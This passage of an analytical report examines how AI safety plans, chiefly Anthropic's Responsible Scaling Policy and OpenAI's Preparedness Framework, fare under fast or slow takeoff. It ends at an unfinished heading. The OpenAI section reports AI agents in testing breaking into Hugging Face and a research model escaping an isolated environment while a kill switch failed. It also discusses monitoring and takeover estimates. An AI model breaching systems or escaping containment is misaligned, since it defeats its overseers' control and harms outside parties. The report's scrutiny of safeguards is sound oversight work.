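# Which AI safety plans still work if takeoff is much faster or slower than expected

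## Takeoff speed and how a safety plan depends on it

In AI safety, takeoff is the transition from AI that can do the work of human AI researchers to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody knows how long this transition would take, and serious guesses range from under three months to over ten years.

AI companies, governments and independent researchers have published plans for getting through takeoff safely, and every plan rests on an assumption about how long takeoff will last. A company that promises stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain level of ability assumes that it will have time to build them, which it won't if takeoff is very fast. Two governments that agree to slow down assume that their agreement will last as long as the danger does, but a very slow takeoff would outlast the agreement.

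People often confuse takeoff speed with timelines, which concern when takeoff will begin. Someone can expect AI to match human researchers next year but take another decade to go far beyond them. Someone else can expect AI not to match human researchers until at least 2040, but then to go far beyond them within a few months.

Takeoff speed also differs from the speed at which AI changes the economy. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 study of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that getting businesses to use it for nearly all of those tasks would take about ten years. Companies adopt new technology slowly, workers resist being replaced, and people hesitate to hand decisions to machines even when they have good evidence that the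 machines are safe. Some researchers think institutions will determine how quickly AI has effects, whatever the technology can do. Davidson's ten-year guess assumed aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what its developers and users intend. Misaligned systems might change the world much faster because they would act without waiting for permission.

A developer could have something close to superintelligence on its own servers while employment and productivity statistics still look ordinary, so a safety plan that takes effect only after visible economic disruption may start too late.

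### The feedback loop

Forecasts of a fast takeoff are based on a feedback loop in which AI systems take over the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems, which then do that work faster. Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose, as a toy model, that AI already does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software efficiency is the useful AI work a developer gets out of each chip. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

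Suppose the first doubling of the research total takes 12 months. The next doubling needs twice as much work. With r = 2, the software is by then four times as efficient, so the AI researchers do four times as much work per month and the second doubling takes 12 × 2 ÷ 4 = 6 months. The third takes 3 months. With r = 0.5, the software is only 1.41 times as efficient after the first doubling, so the second takes 12 × 2 ÷ 1.41, or about 17 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

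| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (r) | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |

The months in the top row never add up to more than 24, no matter how many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually stop any real process from continuing like this, but a great deal could happen first. In the bottom row, research slows down but never stops, and a takeoff could easily last a decade.

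The main reason to doubt the top row is that researchers need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In that model, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed. If the top row is recalculated this way, software that is four times as efficient still supplies four times the labour, but research goes only twice as fast. The second doubling then takes 12 × 2 ÷ 2 = 12 months, and growth is steady instead of explosive.

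This probably overstates the drag, because better software also lets many experiments run on less compute. But it could understate the drag if the experiments that matter are the very large ones and no amount of clever labour can substitute for them. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over the values of r and the weight of compute, which are hard to observe from outside a company.

Other constraints could also slow takeoff. Some research steps depend on earlier ones, so even a million copies of an AI researcher cannot start the fifth experiment until the fourth has given a result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, includes a July 2026 report in its forecast collection *The future of AI* on how this constraint could delay runaway growth even after AI has taken over the research. Developers must also retrain a model before they can use most improvements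 to it, and when forecasters added this delay to their forecasting model, they got fewer very short takeoffs. People can also slow the process for as long as they remain part of it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude produced so much code in the first half of 2026 that human review of it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

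### Estimates up to the middle of 2026

For some years Davidson's 2023 study was the standard reference for takeoff speed. Davidson estimated about a 10% chance of a takeoff in under three months, 25% in under one year, 50% in under three years and 80% in under ten. These figures are now mostly of historical interest. They also need careful reading because Davidson measured from an early starting point, AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, to AI that could do all of them. Counting only tasks within AI research, Davidson estimated a slower takeoff, with about a 10% chance of under one year and 70% of under ten. Davidson separately guessed that going from human-level AI to superintelligence, the period closest to takeoff as defined above, would take less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower.

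Davidson's estimates also depended considerably on how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. The central case assumed about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. Lowering that to about 10^31 raised the chance of a takeoff of under a year from 25% to around 40%. In this model, then, early takeoffs tend to be fast, which is a problem for any safety plan that needs time both before and during takeoff.

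Later forecasters used milestones inside AI companies. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicts a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Two of the group's members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked the scenario's measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or roughly a year and a half. By July 2026, their estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%.

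The group had meanwhile rebuilt its forecasting model. Using the new version, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), its members expected full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had with the old one. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the coding, an estimate that was overturned in 2026.

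METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects a slower and smoother takeoff. Its model is deliberately simple, with 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In the median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most runs AI efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. These gains come from existing trends in compute and automation continuing, without a sudden leap. For planners, this means that a gradual takeoff can still lead to extreme AI progress.

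### What Anthropic and METR measured in 2026

Until recently, all such forecasts lacked direct evidence of what drives them, which is how much AI development is speeding up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of AI models cannot provide this evidence, because a test score does not show how much faster the next model is being developed. Only developers can see that, and in the autumn of 2026 one of them released some of its evidence.

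In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of indicators meant for the public, outside evaluators and governments. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, reported the headline figure, that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. The share had been under 1% in February.

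IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task at the level just below full autonomy, where it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work that Anthropic measured, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

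Anthropic's product graded its own contribution, so the measured level may be too high. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to attribute to lenient grading, because the grading would have had to become more lenient at the same rate.

The 26% is a share of tasks, and we can't work out from it how much Claude speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% went on as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude also helps people do their 74% faster, the speed-up could be much larger. If everyone is waiting for chips to run experiments, it could be close to zero.

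METR studied the rate of progress directly. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal performance data, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The finding surprised people who follow this closely. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

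Lorica notes that the factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, so the public cannot check it.

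Another possible reading is that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with this, with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Such jumps do happen without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and nobody credits that acceleration to automated researchers. It began at about the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

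Cotra draws out an implication that is the strongest reason to take METR's result seriously. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Under the square-root model described earlier, that takes four to nine times the research labour. Easy ideas then run out sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. When asked informally, Anthropic's staff estimated that internal models speed them up by about twelve times.

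These conversions are imprecise, and much depends on them. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold labour speed-up, some ten times what it then observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, calls that very hard to believe and guesses fivefold. A staff that works twelve times as fast has already more than doubled the pace of progress if the fivefold figure is right, but is far from doing so if the fortyfold figure is. Self-reports are weak evidence for either conclusion. The amount of code provides a partial check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated that researchers' output had more than doubled, assuming the lines are as good as they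 used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

None of this settles takeoff speed, because a doubled pace doesn't show whether the feedback loop will keep raising the pace. In terms of the table, Anthropic could have doubled its pace with r above 1 or below it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most in telling the two rows apart.

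In their November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nonetheless took METR's numbers to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now think it likely that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their methods give somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher. Straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gives the summer or autumn of 2027, a trend in staff self-reports gives mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

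Most of this is about when takeoff begins. The update is less direct about how long takeoff lasts, but the two milestones are close together, so these forecasters must see a fair chance of getting from one to the other in under a year. They also cite a toy model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the loop. The model assumes from the start that this condition, r > 1 in the table, holds.

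Opinion outside the group varies more. Mowshowitz (2026) collects a range of reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others are sceptical.

### Three cases

With this much uncertainty, a safety plan needs testing against more than one takeoff length. This report uses three, as test cases rather than forecasts: about three months (fast), about eighteen months (middle), and ten years or more (slow). Three months is the shortest takeoff to which Davidson gave a probability. Eighteen months is roughly how long the AI 2027 takeoff would last at the slower pace of early 2026. Davidson gave a one-in-five chance to a takeoff longer than ten years, while arguing that this would require human-level AI to be very hard to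 build.

The slow case is still worth planning for after the news of November 2026, because forecasters who recently underestimated the speed-up could now be overestimating it. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers.

### The response test

Many safety plans have the form of a tripwire. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which the plan requires stronger safeguards or a stop, and promises to act when a model reaches it. Such a plan works only if the response is in place before the danger arrives. Four numbers decide this:

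D + P ≤ G / s

Here D is the detection delay, in months, between a model crossing the threshold and the developer finding out. P is the time it takes to prepare the safeguard. G is the number of months from threshold to danger at today's pace of progress, and s is the speed-up relative to that pace. Planners call each of these a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the plan would fail if the assumption were wrong.

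A plan with G = 12, D = 3 and P = 6 passes at today's pace (s = 1), because the response takes 9 months and 12 are available. If progress is four times as fast, the response still takes 9 months but only 3 are available, so the plan falls 6 months short. The break-even point is s = 12 ÷ 9, so the plan fails if progress speeds up by more than a third.

A speed-up of a third is well within the range METR may already have seen. Suppose a company set G at 12 months in mid-2025, based on the pace of progress then. If progress has since sped up by a factor of 2, METR's central estimate, the gap has shrunk to 6 months and the plan fails. If the factor is 1.4, the estimate that includes other companies' models, the gap is 8.6 months and the plan just fails. If it is 1.1, the bottom of the range, the gap is 10.9 months and the plan passes. This assumes that progress on well-defined tasks is a fair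 measure of progress toward danger, which may not be true.

The speed-up may also rise while the response is under way. If s is 1 for the first three months after the threshold, 2 for the next three, and 4 from then on, the twelve months' worth of progress takes only six and three quarter months, even though the plan looked safe on the day the model crossed the threshold.

Fully building the safeguard in advance helps less than one might hope. It reduces P to zero, but at s = 4 the three months of detection still use up the entire gap. If AI instead does the preparation four times as fast, detection and preparation together take 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 months, and only 3 are available. Detection has to get faster too, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to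 measure. Three months is a reasonable value for D, given that METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate a single speed-up.

The yardstick cases set an upper limit on the right-hand side of the test. If the threshold is at the start of takeoff and the danger comes by the end, the fast case leaves at most three months for detection and preparation together. The middle case leaves at most eighteen months, which is enough for the plan above unless the danger comes in the first nine.

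### The duration test

Slow progress makes the response test easy to pass, but safeguards have to last longer. At a quarter of today's pace (s = 0.25), the same 12-month gap stretches to 48 months. The plan that needs 9 months to respond has time to spare, but its safeguard, and whatever that safeguard depends on, must hold for all 48. The duration test is whether a safeguard, an agreement or a lead over rivals lasts as long as the plan needs it. On these numbers, a developer that plans to use a 12-month lead over its competitors for safety work would have no lead left for the last three years. In the slow case itself, the gap could be 120 months or more, which is long enough for the government to change several times and for computing power that only a few companies could once afford to become widely available.

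Changing a plan to pass one test can make the other harder to pass. A developer can pass the response test at s = 4 by setting the threshold much earlier, so that G is 36 months instead of 12. The gap is then 36 ÷ 4 = 9 months, just long enough to pass. But if progress slows to a quarter of today's pace, the same threshold requires the developer to keep its safeguards up for 36 ÷ 0.25 = 144 months (twelve years) before the danger arrives, while competitors regularly question whether the precautions are worthwhile.

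## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published a tripwire plan of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first AI company to do so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times, and the revisions show what can happen to such a plan as AI models approach its thresholds.

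### The original promise

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which set out in advance what Anthropic would do if its models reached a certain level of ability. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the files needed to run it. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

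Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures that kept the risks acceptable.

One feature of the policy's early design suited a fast takeoff. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) below a threshold, and it tested after every fourfold increase. However fast progress went, at least one test would fall inside that buffer, with at least a 1.5-fold increase remaining. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, that 1.5-fold increase takes about 2.2 months. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 1.1 months. Neither is long enough to build much from scratch. Anthropic switched on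 its level 3 safeguards seven months after describing its plans for them in October 2024.

Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, after thirteen months, because testing methods could not show how far a model was from a threshold. It also lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six because it found that three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

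### What replaced it

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had done little, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The higher levels would also require some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that it was not currently possible to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

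Anthropic also worried about competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold, one for Anthropic and one for the whole industry. For AI that automates AI research, the industry list includes security that can withstand well-funded attackers, controls that bind even a company's chief executive, and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry list alone, but its own list commits it to ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and better in-house attacks on its safeguards.

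Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is proceeding despite them. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk.

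Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a careless rival is close behind, which is the case people worry about most, Anthropic says it would strongly consider delaying but doesn't promise to.

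### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The case against Anthropic is that it gave up its promise just as a threshold came near. It had promised to wait until its safeguards were ready, whatever other companies did. Promising in advance is meant to stop a company from reconsidering once waiting would hurt it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It dropped the promise two weeks later. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that pauses, had not yet happened.

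Anthropic changed the policy openly, and had always called it a living document. It could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that as contrary to the policy's spirit. GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, although it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. This is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but it supports much of the critics' case, because if Anthropic would not have kept the promise, it was never much protection.

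### A threshold that is hard to rule out

The threshold for automated AI research matters most for takeoff, and Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower threshold covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper covered AI that dramatically sped up progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of overall progress in AI, not of researchers' productivity.

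Since July there have been two ways to cross the threshold. One is that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic deliberately excluded from the doubling rule the case in which AI does much of the work but overall progress stays steady or slows, which happens in the toy model of the feedback loop when r is 1 or less. The doubling rule therefore works well for a fast takeoff, but a slow one might not cross the threshold for years, until AI could replace the whole research staff.

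Tests help little here, because a test can rule out an ability only if the model fails it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic's best task-based tests had also stopped being informative, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report.

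Anthropic then had to rely on estimates of its own pace. In the public version of its August report, it estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

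On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible, but they leave a gap in the policy, because the rule on outside review applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not named one.

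### Reports and deadlines against the response test

A Risk Report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may not come for six months. A change the day after one report's cut-off can therefore go unreported for about seven months. Outside reviewers then have another 30 days to comment. In the earlier example, danger arrives 12 months after the threshold at the old pace of progress. Even with every safeguard built in advance, a seven-month delay fails the response test if progress is more than 1.7 times as fast, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 2 times.

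Outside review has been slower than that in practice. METR published its reviews of the research section of the February report on 8 May, and they did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

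Anthropic's staff can act without waiting for a Risk Report, and the policy has a faster rule for models used inside the company. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. But it could make that determination long after the model became dangerous. As Zinner notes, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. If its models did cross the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic took nearly four months to say so, which is longer than the three months that the whole fast case takes.

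With reports six months apart, a three-month takeoff starting at a random time would have a 50% chance of falling entirely between two of them. In the middle case, Anthropic would publish three to six reports, enough for outsiders to notice a trend and object. In the slow case, it would publish at least twenty.

A different weakness of the Roadmap is that its deadlines don't move when AI progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from 19 February 2026 to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme together. Anthropic gave itself 316 days, until 1 January 2027, and finished in 229, on 6 October. If AI progress over those months was more than about 1.4 times as fast as Anthropic had assumed when it set the date, the work was still late relative to the models it was supposed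 to protect against.

Another deadline looks worse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on 19 October Anthropic promised a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Those 88 days are about as long as the entire fast case, and the framework is due more than two months after Anthropic declared the threshold met. Requiring Anthropic to finish a goal before models reach a stated ability would avoid this problem, though Anthropic would again need a reliable way to measure that ability.

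### The pause commitment against the duration test

The original promise lasted 29 months, from 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026. That is longer than takeoff lasts in the middle case, but a promise made before takeoff must also cover the time until takeoff begins. Anthropic withdrew the promise eight and a half months before it declared the threshold met. If takeoff had begun on the day of that declaration, the promise would have needed to last 41 months to cover the fast case, 56 to cover the middle case and 158, or about thirteen years, to cover the slow case.

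The promise was easy for Anthropic to keep while the thresholds were far away and would have been much harder to keep once they were close. Any voluntary promise to pause has this problem, so the 29 months this one lasted may be a better guide to how long such promises last than Anthropic's intentions in 2023. This is only one company's experience, but there is little other evidence.

The promise tied to competitors can lapse even sooner, because it lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. A six-month lead would cover the entire fast case but only a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its rivals' secret models, which it might not get within three months.

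### Whether flexibility is better

Anthropic could reply that nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be like, so a policy that can change is safer than a fixed one. This argument has some merit. The current threshold covers expected progress, so Anthropic could declare it met before any model met it. Anthropic has also gone beyond its written commitments. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's stock-market filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

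But a pause on general release does not stop Anthropic from using new models for its own research, and that use drives the feedback loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wants the industry to slow down but still calls pausing development infeasible and undesirable. The policy's flexibility also does not guarantee a quick response. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the nineteen weeks after the February rewrite, but its policy page listed no new version on 2 December, three weeks after the company declared the threshold met.

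The policy's history also shows that a company can change its tests while remaining committed to acting on the results. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced several of its testing methods but kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. New evidence about measurement was a good reason to change the tests but a much weaker reason to drop the promise. Anthropic later dropped it mainly because of what competitors and governments were doing.

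### In the fast and slow cases

In the fast case, Anthropic could rely only on safeguards already running when takeoff began. These include its weapons filters, its security controls and whatever logging and automated monitoring it had finished. Its promise to delay could also matter a great deal if it had a clear lead and recognised the situation in time. The next Risk Report, the outside review and any unfinished Roadmap goals would probably come too late.

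The reports are much better suited to a slow takeoff. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters had a gap that no one there had noticed for eleven months. Regular reporting can expose this sort of failure when there are years to fix it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Their value over a decade would depend on how freely outsiders could comment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but it did remove material from METR's later study of research speed.

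Laws in California, New York and the European Union now push developers to publish safety frameworks, so some form of public reporting could last through a slow takeoff even if Anthropic lost interest in it. The promise to pause has no such legal support, and Anthropic's board can change it at any time after consulting the company's oversight trust.

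## OpenAI's training safeguards and proposed shared capability limits

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to act on it. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 and now wants its competitors to agree on capability limits that none of them will cross until safety research catches up.

OpenAI used to be more hopeful about takeoff speed. In February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the safest takeoff would start early and go slowly. An early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate and leave fewer spare chips available for a sudden jump. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from each generation of AI. Altman thought an early start would make a slow takeoff more likely, but in Davidson's model, published the same year, early takeoffs tend to be fast. OpenAI's newer proposals would deliberately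 slow takeoff.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's tripwire plan dates from December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold opens up a new route to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

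For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of progress, such as from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would have to sustain that pace, about four weeks per generation, "for several months".

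The lagging indicator is nearly useless in the fast case. If "several" means three and the acceleration starts with takeoff, OpenAI would confirm the acceleration on about the last day of takeoff, after three generations of models. In the middle case, confirmation would take only a sixth of takeoff. In the slow case, OpenAI might never see a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the leading indicator for warning in both the fast and slow cases, which requires it to recognise a superhuman researcher when it has one. Anthropic's trouble with tests that its models pass suggests this won't be easy.

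OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The idea is that once one dangerous model is available, a second adds little danger. But every developer can reason this way, and being more careful than the least careful developer is a low standard. The clause matters most in a slow takeoff, because over ten years some developer will very probably release such a model. In a three-month takeoff, OpenAI might not have time to confirm that this had happened.

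### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

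Meanwhile, a few days of evaluations had raised a second concern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this was the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model over cyber concerns. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had rated so highly, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

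OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, it halted part of the work and continued the rest under the new controls. It could argue that it kept its promise because it specified the controls as it went along. But it had known since April 2025 that it would need them, and it was still finishing them when it already had the model.

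OpenAI restarted the large run only three weeks after the warning about Astra, although it had a head start from its work after the July incident. Anthropic, by comparison, took seven months to switch on its level 3 safeguards. Three weeks of preparation would take up only about a quarter of even the fast case.

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model gained limited internet access from a supposedly isolated environment despite the new safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and notified human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. The kill switch then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the affected run. It also held back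 a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, under which developers would have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour. This makes safety cases particularly hard to rely on in a fast takeoff. If a new generation arrives every four weeks, the argument for the last one may no longer apply by the time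 reviewers finish checking it. In a slow takeoff, OpenAI could see which arguments held up and improve the method.

### Halts that take seconds and decisions that take weeks

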